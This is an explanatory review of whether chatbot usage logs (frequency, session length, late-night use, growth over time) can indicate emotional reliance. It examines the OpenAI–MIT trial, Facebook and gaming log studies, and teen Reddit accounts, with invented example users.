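# Usage patterns as signs of emotional reliance on chatbots

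## What usage logs record and what emotional reliance means

Emotional reliance on a chatbot means depending on it for comfort or support so much that it displaces other sources of comfort, or that its absence causes distress. The chatbot may be a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or a companion app designed for company, such as Replika. The operator of either kind holds telemetry, which is data the service records automatically about its use, including times, durations, message counts and sometimes labels that software assigns to conversations. Researchers have proposed several patterns in these data as markers of harmful reliance. A marker is something measurable used as a sign of a state that nobody observes directly, and it need not cause that state.

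Much of the evidence comes from two paired studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed conversations on the live service and surveyed its users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and answered questionnaires during that time.

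### One user, one week

Suppose a service keeps the following line on one of its users. The person and the figures are invented.

> User 48213 | active 7 of 7 days | 26 sessions | 340 messages sent | est. 210 minutes | 9 sessions begun between midnight and 4 a.m. | label "seeking support" on 6 conversations | minutes up 40% on previous week

This use comes to 30 minutes a day, which is heavy by the standard of the trial. Fang and colleagues recorded an average of 5.32 minutes a day, and 27.65 for their heaviest participant. The use is also growing, much of it happens at night, and software has found requests for support in six conversations.

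That line could have come from a night-shift nurse who was revising for an exam and complaining about her supervisor between practice questions, or from a man whose wife died in January and who has stopped returning his brother's calls, and nothing in the record distinguishes them. It doesn't show whether the user has tried to cut down, whether the 3 a.m. sessions cut into their sleep, who else they can talk to, or how they would feel if the service were down for a week. It also covers only one service, and about a third of the trial's participants had used other assistant chatbots more than a few times a week.

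*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use a chatbot a similar amount can do so for casual enjoyment, for a little extra reassurance, or as a central way of managing their emotions. Whether someone is emotionally reliant depends mostly on which of these roles the chatbot plays.

### Three layers of telemetry

The most basic layer is clock and count data: when sessions start, how many messages pass, how long it all takes. These look like hard facts, and the counts are. Minutes are softer. A service has no direct record of whether someone is reading a reply or has gone to make tea, so Fang and colleagues estimated the time spent typing and reading from the messages exchanged, using rules of thumb. They still preferred minutes to message counts, because people tend to put several questions into one typed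 message but ask them one at a time aloud. Phang and colleagues went the other way. Their "power users" were people whose number of messages in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, put them in the top 1,000 on some day. So even within this pair of studies, "heavy use" refers to two different quantities. (The trial also has nothing to offer on late-night use, since the researchers did not collect the time of day.)

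An operator can supplement timing data with automatic labels for the content of conversations. A language model reads a transcript and answers a set question about it, such as whether the user is seeking support. Phang and colleagues stored only the answers, which let them study emotional content without anyone reading the conversations. But a label is an interpretation, and a classifier may well record despair when a novelist asks for help with a despairing monologue.

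The remaining layer is change over time. An operator can see it only by linking records to a lasting identifier, as Phang and colleagues did when they followed about 6,000 heavy voice users for three months. Tracking change helps with the nurse, whose nightly use looks the same in March as in November, but not with someone who settled into two hours of nightly confiding a year ago and has stayed at that level, because that record also shows no change.

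### The outcomes these patterns are supposed to predict

Telemetry becomes evidence of anything only when somebody sets it beside an independent measure of how the person is doing. Fang and colleagues used four such measures, all of them questionnaires:

| Outcome | What it means | Questionnaire | Range | Sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | The subjective feeling of isolation | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items (ULS-8) | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | How often one feels there is nobody to turn to |
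| Socialization | Contact with family and friends | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items (LSNS-6) | 0 (no one) to 5 (nine or more people) | How many friends one could call on for help |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot, and distress at separation from it | "Craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Losing access to the chatbot would be unbearable |
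| Problematic use | Preoccupation, loss of control, withdrawal or harm to the rest of life | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS), 11 items | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Having tried to use the chatbot less, and failed |

Each score is the average of a person's answers, after the researchers reverse the scores for items worded in the opposite direction (being outgoing, for example, counts against loneliness). The trial measured both loneliness and socialization because the number of friends a person has doesn't determine whether they feel lonely.

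Emotional dependence is narrower than emotional reliance. The original scale has nine items about dependence on another person, and the trial reworded five of them for a chatbot. All five concern need and distress. None covers whether the chatbot has replaced anyone, so replacement can show up only indirectly, through the socialization score. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* explains that, in relationships between people, researchers include the displacement of other support in what they mean by emotional dependency. It adds that the evidence does not establish the pattern as a clinical disorder when the partner is a companion AI.

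The wording of one of the five items is also a problem. It says, roughly, that the person always needs the chatbot to be available, and both the bereaved man and a programmer with a deadline might agree with that. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that home-made measures of "AI dependence" in general may confound emotional dependence with functional dependence, where a person needs a tool to get work done.

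The problematic-use scale has a different weakness when compared with a log. Some of its items are about amount of use, including opening the chatbot without having meant to, spending progressively more time on it, and spending too much time on it despite problems. Logged minutes also measure amount of use, so a correlation between them and this score is partly built in.

### High engagement and addiction

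Many people spend hours a day on an activity and are fine. The psychologists John Charlton and Ian Danforth studied this in 2007 among players of an online game, asking them questions modelled on the usual criteria for behavioural addiction. Keen players thought about the game a lot, got a buzz from it, and wanted more of it whether or not they were in trouble, so these criteria were peripheral. The core signs of addiction were conflict with the rest of life, withdrawal symptoms, relapse after trying to stop, and play that crowds out other activities.

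The problematic-use scale averages both sorts of criterion. Someone who agrees fully that the chatbot lingers in their thoughts and that they spend more and more time on it, but disagrees fully with the other nine items, scores 1.73. Someone who agrees fully that they have failed to cut down and that they are losing sleep, but disagrees fully with the rest, gets the same score. On Charlton and Danforth's account, the first person is an enthusiast and the second may need help.

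Logs are less useful than the questionnaire here because hours and growth in hours bear mainly on the peripheral criteria. Of the core signs, relapse might appear in a log as several days without use followed by a return, but a holiday would look the same. Fang and colleagues cite another study of gamers, in which the more intensely involved players had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely players who played casually. They similarly conclude that high usage alone cannot explain how chatbot users fare.

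### Is "chatbot addiction" a real condition?

No official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists, and researchers disagree about whether there should be one. They have already created at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* criticizes this approach and points out that new technologies regularly set off moral panics. It warns against calling intensive or habitual use an addiction without convincing evidence of, among other things, negative consequences and impaired control.

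A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reaches a compatible conclusion. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports that a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo compared what 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots had measured with strict psychological definitions of attachment and addiction. Attachment in the strict sense means that a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when they part. Addiction requires loss of control, the crowding out of other priorities, or persistence despite real harm. The reviewers conclude that the studies do not show that bonds with these machines amount to either. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement, on which going to a chatbot for reassurance is not in itself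 a disorder.

The review is modest evidence, though. The records of its original database search were lost, so the team had to verify its sources one by one, and the resulting set is not exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies had not passed peer review. The phrase "falls short of showing" also describes only the literature, so some people may be addicted but not yet properly studied.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such people and presented their work at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online discussion boards, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. The "genie" in the title refers to the chatbot's capacity to give people exactly what they want for almost no effort. Users described failed attempts to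 quit and chatbots that dominated their thoughts at the expense of other activities, which are the kinds of evidence the sceptics say they need. The researchers sort the cases into escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship (treating the chatbot as a friend or partner) and "epistemic rabbit holes", where users are drawn into endless inquiry.

According to CP24's *It's just been my best friend* (2026), the posts came from users who already called themselves addicted or worried that they might be. Because the sample was selected this way, it can show that such experiences exist and what they are like, but not how common they are or whether a clinician would find an addiction, a depression that takes this form, or a habit the person dislikes.

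Questionnaires don't settle what counts as emotional reliance either. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use" and found "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" used interchangeably. Most of the scales take their criteria from research on behavioural addictions, so they tend to presuppose that AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming, which is what needed testing. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, is based on the American psychiatric manual's criteria for internet gaming disorder. Another study in the review borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. The mismatch between aim and measure was worst in the six studies that set out to examine psychological or emotional dependence. By the reviewers' own recoding of the questions, only one clearly measured it, while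 four measured behavioural addiction or compulsive use.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about the label, at least for now. But the people in Shen's sample who cannot stop have a problem whatever one calls it, and "problematic use" describes it without implying a diagnosis. The typology also matters for designing a marker, because software that counts pet names and pleas for comfort might catch the companionship cases but would probably miss someone who is up until four every morning asking about cosmology.

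### Three jobs for a marker

How accurate a marker must be depends on its use. Describing a population requires the least accuracy, for example when comparing how common support-seeking is among heavy and light users, or in speech and typing. A marker can be wrong about many individuals and still be useful for this, as long as its errors aren't concentrated in one of the groups. Phang and colleagues present their labels only for this purpose, as descriptive statistics rather than a precise account of individual interactions.

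Screening individuals takes stronger evidence than a difference between group averages, because each error affects a particular person. Researchers have to compare the marker with a separate judgement of how each person is doing, and count both the people it misses and the people it wrongly flags. They can easily move from comparing groups to screening individuals without this evidence. Fang and colleagues sketch four patterns of interaction, including a "technology-dependent" one that combines heavy use, impersonal topics and requests for advice, and they hope these patterns will help platforms recognise vulnerable users. They also note that they linked each element to the outcomes separately and that the elements need not occur together in the same individual, so their analysis does not show that any participant fitted the whole pattern.

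Forecasting harm is harder still. The marker has to be accurate about individuals, appear before the harm, and predict it better than the person's initial state does, since people who start out lonely or dependent tend to stay so. The widower's line in the log might reflect the start of a long withdrawal from other people, or a difficult few months. Telling these apart takes a long follow-up, but the platform study tracked its heavy users for only three months, and the trial lasted 28 days.

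## Frequency, session length and late-night use

A chatbot service records the time of every message it receives. Analysts compute frequency, session length and late-night use from those times, and two careful analysts can get very different results from the same log.

### What each measure counts

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Active days | Days in a period on which the person sent at least one message |
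| Sessions per day | Runs of messages with no pause longer than a chosen limit (the inactivity gap), divided by the number of days |
| Session length | Time from the first message of a run to the last |
| Total duration | All session lengths added up, or an estimate of the time spent typing and reading |
| Night share | Sessions, messages or minutes that fall within fixed night hours, as a share of the total |
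| Change over months | Average use in a recent period compared with an earlier period of the same length |

"Frequency" usually means active days or sessions per day, while duration and session length measure how much time someone spends using the chatbot.

The inactivity gap causes most of the trouble. Suppose a user (invented, like the one above) sends fourteen messages on a Tuesday, at these times:

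> 00:40, 00:52, 01:15, 07:30, 07:34, 12:10, 12:31, 12:38, 18:00, 18:25, 22:50, 22:58, 23:20, 23:55

| Inactivity gap | Sessions | Average length | Total duration | Sessions begun between midnight and 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11 | 1.7 minutes | 19 minutes | 27% |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 20.3 minutes | 122 minutes | 17% |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 31.4 minutes | 157 minutes | 20% |

Raising the inactivity cutoff between sessions from 10 minutes to 30 nearly halves the number of sessions and raises measured use from 19 minutes to 122. Both results are defensible, because between 00:52 and 01:15 the user may have been reading a long reply in bed, or may have put the phone down, tried to sleep and given up. A session with only one message has a length of zero under this rule, so brief contacts add to the number of sessions but not to the minutes of use. The share of sessions at night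 can rise or fall with a longer cutoff, because merging sessions reduces both the night-time count and the total.

The share of late-night sessions also depends on which hours count as night. With a 10-minute gap, 27% of Tuesday's sessions began between midnight and 4 a.m., and 45% began between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Researchers have used both definitions.

Counting the hours in which a person uses a chatbot avoids having to choose how long a gap separates two sessions. Cheng, Burke and Goetz Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, divided each day into 24 one-hour bins and counted the bins in which a person used the site. If messages are counted the same way, Tuesday's log fills seven bins. The count reflects how far use spreads through the day, which seems closer to the idea of reliance than minutes of use do.

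Cheng and colleagues counted a new ordinary session after a gap of 60 seconds. That works for Facebook, which can log when its app is active on the screen, so a pause means that the person has left. It doesn't work for a chatbot log built only from messages, because someone who takes two minutes to read each answer would start a new session with every question. The Tuesday user would have fourteen sessions of zero length.

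### People whom the measures misplace

A programmer might keep the chatbot open all day and ask it something every 15 minutes. If 10 minutes of inactivity ends a session, she has about thirty sessions, each of length zero. If the cutoff is 30 minutes, she has two sessions of nearly four hours, split by lunch. She ranks near the top on active days and hour bins under either cutoff, and on total duration under the longer one. She would be annoyed if the service went down, but she relies on it for working code rather than emotional support.

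A man who fears panic attacks might send a chatbot a short message three times a day asking whether his racing heart is dangerous, and be unable to leave the house until he has the answer. He spends perhaps two minutes a day doing this, well under the average in the trial by Fang and colleagues. He is a clear case of emotional reliance, yet he ranks among the lightest users by total duration and session length. Frequency is a better indicator because he is active several times every day, but it can't distinguish him from someone who asks each day for a recipe, a football score and the weather.

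Night share can also be misleading. A warehouse worker on permanent nights who uses the chatbot during his 2 a.m. break may have a night share of 100%, although he is at work then. If he were losing sleep to the chatbot, he would be using it at, say, 11 a.m., which would look like ordinary daytime use in the log. An operator can partly correct for this by learning each person's usual pattern and looking for departures from it. This doesn't work for people on rotating shifts, because their usual pattern changes every week or two.

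A user with insomnia is a harder case, because she really is using the chatbot at 3 a.m., when she would like to be asleep. The chatbot may be keeping her awake, or she may have been awake already and turned to it because nobody else was available. Either way, the share of her use that happens at night could still be a useful sign of distress. But it would primarily be a sign of insomnia, and would indicate reliance on a chatbot only if she would otherwise have coped in some other way.

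Recorded local times can also be wrong. If a service infers local time from the network connection, a woman in California whose traffic passes through a server in London appears to be eight hours ahead. Her sessions between 4 and 8 p.m. are recorded between midnight and 4 a.m., and any real night-time use is recorded as morning use. Researchers can exclude such people. In *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults*, a May 2026 draft based on play logs, Földes excluded 120 of 1,841 people, about one in fifteen, because they had no valid time zone. An operator that screens all its users has to decide how to handle these cases.

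Measuring change over months works well for people with stable habits, such as the programmer and the warehouse worker, but badly for anyone who has just started. Nearly every new user's usage grows, as does a student's in the weeks before an exam. Percentages also exaggerate growth from a low starting point. Going from 5 minutes a day to 10 is a rise of 100%, while going from two hours to two and a half is a rise of 25%.

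### How often against how long

These cases and one recent survey suggest that frequency might be a better marker than time spent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. They recruited participants between June and August 2025 through an internal newsletter for interns and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered four questions about their use on seven-point scales and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they were dependent on chatbots.

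| Question | Correlation with self-rated dependence | Median, dependent group | Median, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they use chatbots | 0.53 | 5 | 3 |
| How their use has changed over time | 0.35 | 5 | 4 |
| How long ago they first used one | 0.21 | 4 | 4 |
| How long they use one in a single sitting | 0.17 | 2 | 2 |

The correlations are Spearman coefficients, which compare how people rank on two questions. A value of 0 means the rankings have no consistent relation, and 1 means they match. The dependent group is the 74 people who agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent. They typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the other 216 typically used one several times a week. Milton and colleagues counted a relationship as significant only if the correlation held after correction for 80 comparisons and the two groups also differed by a wide margin. Frequency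 and change over time met both criteria, but time since first use and session length did not. The researchers suggest that frequency and change may be the more useful signs of dependence.

A gap between 0.53 and 0.17 is unlikely to be chance in a sample of this size. Its meaning is less clear, because the participants were not mainly describing emotional reliance. Only five of the 74 gave reasons connected with companionship, such as talking to favourite characters. The others wrote about code, coursework, exercise routines and the habit of asking a chatbot before thinking, although some also used it to vent or calm down. Agreement with a statement about being emotionally dependent on chatbots correlated with the overall rating at 0.39, but the median answer was the lowest possible in both groups. Most participants who described themselves as dependent scored as not dependent on the existing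 scales. The 0.53 figure therefore mainly links frequency to what *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* calls functional dependence.

The correlation may also be partly circular. When the researchers asked what AI dependence is, participants described frequent, habitual use as part of it. People deciding whether to call themselves dependent probably consider how often they open the app. If so, the correlation partly reflects how young adults use the word "dependent".

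All of the usage data is self-reported, in the same questionnaire as the dependence rating, and people who feel dependent may remember more use than they had. Memory is also much less accurate than a log. In Földes's data on gamers, self-reported and recorded playing time correlated at only 0.49. If people know roughly how many times a day they open a chatbot but have little idea how long they stay, session length would show a weaker correlation with dependence even if it mattered just as much. The answers on session length also sit near the bottom of the scale in both groups, and a sample with few long sessions can't show whether four-hour sessions are a bad sign.

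The survey therefore supports frequency as a candidate and does little to rule session length out.

Milton's participants mostly used general assistants. An earlier survey, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), instead covered 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. It examined how usage patterns related to loneliness, using correlations and a regression to look for other factors that might explain or alter the relationship. It also clustered users by their psychosocial traits and usage together. This suits the problem better than a single usage threshold, since quite different people can spend the same number of hours with a chatbot. But the sample included only active users, so it excluded people who had quit, perhaps because the chatbot was harming them, and it had no non-users for comparison.

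Fang and colleagues avoided two weaknesses of these surveys in their trial by estimating minutes from the messages themselves and measuring the same people more than once. They found that more daily minutes went with more loneliness and dependence, so frequency can't simply replace duration as a sign of reliance.

### Late-night use in Facebook's logs

The idea that night-time use is a warning sign is older than chatbots. Questionnaire studies had linked problematic Facebook use to later bedtimes, later rising and insomnia. Cheng and two colleagues, all of whom worked at Facebook, then checked the idea against server records. In May 2018 they surveyed 20,505 US users and matched each person's answers to their activity over the previous four weeks.

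To meet their definition of problematic use, a person had to report serious harm from Facebook to their sleep, relationships, work or school performance, or life as a whole. They also had to report either very little control over their time on the site or strong worry about missing posts. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.1% of US users met both conditions, a figure they call an upper bound. They then compared these people with others of similar age, gender, number of friends and length of membership.

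| Measure over four weeks | Problematic-use group against the others | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 21.6% more | 0.28 |
| Hour bins used per day | More | 0.24 |
| Messages sent | 62.7% more | 0.20 |
| Sessions | 13.5% more | 0.16 |
| Share of sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. | Larger | 0.16 |
| Temporarily deactivated the account | 2.6 times as likely | 0.16 |

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If night share follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.16 means that a randomly chosen person with problematic use has a higher night share than a randomly chosen person without it about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The difference is small, but chance is very unlikely to have produced it among 20,000 people.

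Part of the link between night-time use and problematic Facebook use is built into the definition. One way to qualify as having a problem was to say that Facebook "very often" or "always" cost one sleep, and people who lose sleep to Facebook are bound to use it at night. Testing whether night share reveals anything beyond lost sleep would require looking at people who qualified only through harm to their relationships or work. Facebook's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) warns that cultural norms and expectations, as well as personal experience, may shape people's answers about whether Facebook disrupts their sleep. It adds that there is no agreement in industry or academia on how to measure problematic use. Cheng and colleagues also point out that people who stay up late may be more willing to fill in surveys, which could skew the sample.

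The Facebook figures are also relevant to the young adults' survey. In these logs, total time separated the groups slightly better than hour bins did, and better than the number of sessions. Facebook is a different product, the outcome is different, and the effect sizes differ only modestly, so I would not read much into the exact order. But this is the comparison with recorded use, and it does not support the idea that frequency matters more than time spent.

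Counts of active days can also mislead because people who feel out of control sometimes deactivate their accounts for a while, and this attempt to stop looks like lighter use. Operators can see the deactivation itself, which is a more specific sign than a gap in the log. However, people in the problematic-use group gave much the same reasons for deactivating as everyone else, so deactivation does not identify them either.

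### Late-night gaming

Földes tested the effects of late hours more directly, in gaming. The study used records of individual play sessions on Nintendo, Xbox and Steam from 1,578 adults in Britain and the United States, who also answered questionnaires every two weeks for three months. Földes had registered in advance the predictions that people who played more at night (between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. local time) would sleep worse, sleep less, be sleepier in the daytime and have lower wellbeing.

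Only the prediction about sleep quality was supported. Each extra ten minutes of average nightly play was associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the probability of rating one's sleep fairly bad or very bad. If that relation stays roughly linear, an hour a night corresponds to about five points. For the other three outcomes, Földes ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, not just too small to detect. They ruled out a difference of more than about seven minutes of sleep for each additional 36 minutes of nightly play, and all but similarly small differences in sleepiness and wellbeing.

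In a daily diary kept by some of the American participants, people who habitually played late reported worse sleep than people who didn't, but people did not report a worse night when they played later than was normal for them. This part of the analysis was exploratory. A marker could avoid flagging shift workers by looking for departures from each person's own routine, but in these data such departures had no detectable link to worse sleep. Only stable differences between people did, and a marker based on those could also flag shift workers and natural night owls.

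Many people in the sample were night owls. On free days, their median midpoint of sleep, corrected for sleep debt, was 5:52 a.m. Someone who sleeps seven hours around that midpoint goes to bed at about 2:20 a.m., so more than three hours of the "late-night" window are part of their ordinary evening. Földes had expected late play to harm such people more than others, but found no such pattern in the main analysis.

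These results concern sleep and general wellbeing, so they don't show whether late play is a sign of a gaming problem. Gaming also differs from confiding in a chatbot late at night. But the results weaken the assumption that someone who is active in the small hours is sleeping less or doing badly.

### Late-night use of chatbots

The evidence on chatbots is mostly self-reported. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 CHI conference, analyses 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, where users talk to invented or borrowed characters. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before the company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "craving", used a language model to pick out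 posts whose writers appeared to be 13 to 17, and checked the selection by hand. On a test set of 100 posts, the model's judgements agreed fairly well with a researcher's (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Several teenagers describe losing nights to the chatbot. One stayed in bed and skipped meals, absorbed in stories with the bots, while their sleep schedule fell apart. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in one week, or nearly 13 hours a day. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged under half an hour a day, so the trial did not cover use anywhere near as heavy as these teenagers describe.

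A third writer stayed awake because they had come to think of a character as a lover, knew that an update to the service was coming, and feared he would be gone by morning. In a log, this person and the one absorbed in stories might look identical, with messages arriving steadily until dawn. Distress at a threatened separation is much closer to emotional dependence as the trial's questionnaire defines it, but it would not show up in any measure of when or how long someone chats.

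The study can't show how common any of this is. Sleep loss appears in the quotations and in the paper's summary of reported harms, but the researchers didn't count it as a category, so it has no percentage. The search terms also guaranteed that nearly every post would be about reliance of some sort. Even among these posts, only 13 describe use that began casually and became serious, and 5 describe needing more time or deeper involvement. These low counts are weak evidence against treating change over months as a marker, since people writing a plea for help have no reason to include a usage history. Fifteen posts describe quitting and coming back, and some writers had deleted and reinstalled the app many times. Records of their active days would have the same misleading gaps as those of the Facebook users who deactivated their accounts.

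*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a follow-up study, draws on a much larger collection of 3,930 posts relevant to teenagers. Users again describe emotional dependence and disruption to school and social life, alongside comfort and the chance to rehearse relationships. The larger collection shows that such accounts are more than a few odd cases, but they are still self-reports, which are not a reliable record of when people used chatbots.

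Losing sleep to chatbot use looks uncommon among ordinary users of general assistants. Milton and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with a statement about suffering sleep deprivation from excessive chatbot use. The median answer was the lowest on the scale in both groups, and agreement correlated with self-rated dependence at 0.27, which did not meet their standard for significance. If late-night use is a sign of anything among such users, lost sleep is probably not the main reason.

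Fang and colleagues measured minutes of use per day, regardless of the hour, so their results neither support nor refute late-night use as a marker. The other evidence is a small difference in Facebook's logs (partly built into the definition), a small association with sleep quality among gamers, and some alarming stories from teenagers. I think that justifies testing the marker on chatbot users but not yet relying on it.

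An operator could run a much better test because it already has the timestamps. It would need to ask people when they normally sleep and follow them long enough to tell a bad week from a settled habit. It would also need an outcome measure that doesn't include lost sleep. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has an item on lost sleep, so comparing the full score with the share of use that happens at night would repeat the circularity in the Facebook research. The operator could drop that item or use the emotional dependence scale instead.

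## The four-week trial: does time spent predict loneliness and dependence?

Researchers have studied how long people use chatbots more closely than what time of day they use them. In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT but let them choose how long to talk to it. Those who spent the most time with it tended to finish lonelier and more emotionally dependent, though the differences were small and clearer for dependence than for loneliness.

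### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online service that finds participants for studies, and paid $100 to those who completed the month. Each person got a new ChatGPT account and was told to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. 981 people finished. Men and women took part in almost equal numbers, the largest age group was 31 to 40, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

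The random assignment covered two features of the conversations, with three versions of each:

| Feature | Version | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Text | Typing only, with Advanced Voice Mode switched off |
| Modality | Neutral voice | Speech, with instructions to the model to stay formal and even-tempered whatever the user's mood |
| Modality | Engaging voice | Speech, with instructions to the model to be lively, express feelings and reflect the user's emotions |
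| Conversation type | Open-ended | No set topic |
| Conversation type | Personal | A daily prompt about the participant's own life, such as a treasured memory |
| Conversation type | Non-personal | A practical daily prompt, such as learning to budget |

Crossing the two features gives nine groups of at least 99 people, with an average of 109. People in the voice groups also typed a little, because the platform could not stop them.

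At the end of the trial, all participants answered the questionnaires on loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers had measured loneliness and socialization before the study began, but dependence and problematic use only from the end of week one. Presumably they waited because it makes little sense to ask people how much they would miss an account they have only just opened. But a participant who had already come to depend on the chatbot by day five would have a high first score and might show no change afterwards.

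All nine groups used a chatbot. Phang and colleagues list a comparison group without one among the things they would add if they ran the trial again. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks than before, and also socialized less. This is probably the most quotable result, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. People may be more likely to sign up for a month of paid conversation when they feel lonelier than usual, in which case many of them would have felt better by the end anyway. They could have socialized less because of the time of year.

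Before the trial began, the researchers registered two questions about whether outcomes would differ by modality and by conversation type. They registered no question about usage time, which they included in the main analysis as a variable to adjust for. It became the headline because the registered comparisons showed no differences. Randomisation made the nine groups alike at the outset, apart from chance differences, but it did not make heavy and light users alike. The trial's evidence on usage time is therefore like that from a survey that followed people for a month, though with better records than most.

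Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, whose product was being tested, and the two institutions designed, ran and analysed the trial together. Their choices therefore deserve close scrutiny, although OpenAI had no obvious interest in finding that its heaviest users fared worst.

### Who is missing from the results

The results cover only the 39% of recruits who finished the trial. To finish, participants had to complete the opening, weekly and closing questionnaires, miss no more than three consecutive days of the short daily one, and hold at least ten conversations in their randomly assigned modality.

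These rules exclude people who barely used the chatbot, and they may also exclude some heavy users. Someone who quit in week two because they felt the chatbot was taking over their evenings would have missed the later questionnaires, as would someone who left out of boredom or because of a family illness. If many people left because they were becoming too attached, the trial understates the link between use and dependence. If most left because talking to a chatbot did nothing for them, those who stayed were unusually receptive to it, and the trial may overstate the link for the general public.

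### How the researchers estimated minutes

Time spent in spoken conversations can be measured by adding up the length of the voice clips, but typed conversations have no equivalent, so the researchers used one rule for both. Phang and colleagues describe that rule, which counts each message as the time until the next one if that came within a minute, and as 15 seconds otherwise.

The rule therefore counts 50 seconds for someone who takes 50 seconds to read a reply and answer it, but only 15 seconds for someone who takes four minutes. The invented user's fourteen Tuesday messages came to between 19 and 157 minutes, depending on the inactivity gap. Under this rule they would come to three and a half minutes (counting only the user's own messages), because no two of them are within a minute of each other.

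The researchers checked the rule against spoken conversations, whose true lengths they knew. The estimates broadly matched the true lengths but tended to be too low. They may be too low by more for typed conversations, since the rule ignores how long a message is and how long it took to write.

This error matters because it doesn't shrink everyone's minutes by the same proportion. The measure counts all the time spent in rapid back-and-forth but very little of the time spent in slow, considered use. If two people each spent twenty minutes with ChatGPT, one swapping short remarks about the day and the other working through an explanation of mortgage rates, only the first would look like a heavy user. The trial's measure of time may therefore partly reflect how chatty people are. Among participants with no set topic, casual conversation and small talk made up a growing share of use as usage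 duration rose. That is consistent with this suspicion, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that people who enjoy small talk keep going for longer.

Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, close to the five that the instructions required. Individual daily averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, or from about half an hour to about 13 hours over the whole month. Most people aimed for the minimum, and a small number went far past it.

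For most participants, minutes of use mainly measure how closely they followed an instruction they were paid to follow. Only time beyond the required minimum is much evidence that someone wanted to talk to the chatbot, and few people went far beyond it. Because usage varied so little, any effect of heavy use is also hard to detect.

### What the regression found

To separate usage duration from other influences, Fang and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how much an outcome differs with one factor when the other factors in the calculation stay the same. They predicted each person's final score from their initial score, assigned condition, usage duration, age and gender:

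> final score = a + b₁ × initial score + b₂ × condition + b₃ × daily use + b₄ × age + b₅ × gender + error

The letter a stands for a constant, and the error is whatever the other terms fail to predict. (Condition needs several terms in practice, because there is more than one alternative to compare.) The coefficient b₃ is the one that bears on time. These are the estimates from the March 2025 version of the paper, with a last column that converts b₃ into steps on the questionnaire:

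| Outcome | Daily use (b₃) | Initial score (b₁) | b₃ added up over all the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.24 of a step over 8 items |
| Socialization | −0.05 | 0.87 | −0.30 of a step over 6 items |
| Emotional dependence | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.50 of a step over 5 items |
| Problematic use | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.44 of a step over 11 items |

Before running the regression, the researchers converted daily minutes into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average. So b₃, 0.10, is the difference in final score, in points on the questionnaire's scale, between two people who differ by one standard deviation in daily use, not one minute, and match on everything else in the formula. It can't be compared directly with b₁, 0.76, which is the difference that goes with one point on the initial score.

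The differences for daily use are small. A step in the last column means moving one answer by one place, for example from neutral to mild agreement. If ten participants used the chatbot one standard deviation more than ten matching participants, their answers, added up across the group, would be about five steps higher on emotional dependence and two or three steps higher on loneliness.

Initial scores predict final loneliness and dependence far better than time spent does. Someone who began 0.1 points lonelier than an otherwise similar participant would finish about 0.09 points lonelier, three times the difference associated with one standard deviation of use. For dependence, a starting gap of 0.13 points is associated with the same final difference as one standard deviation of use.

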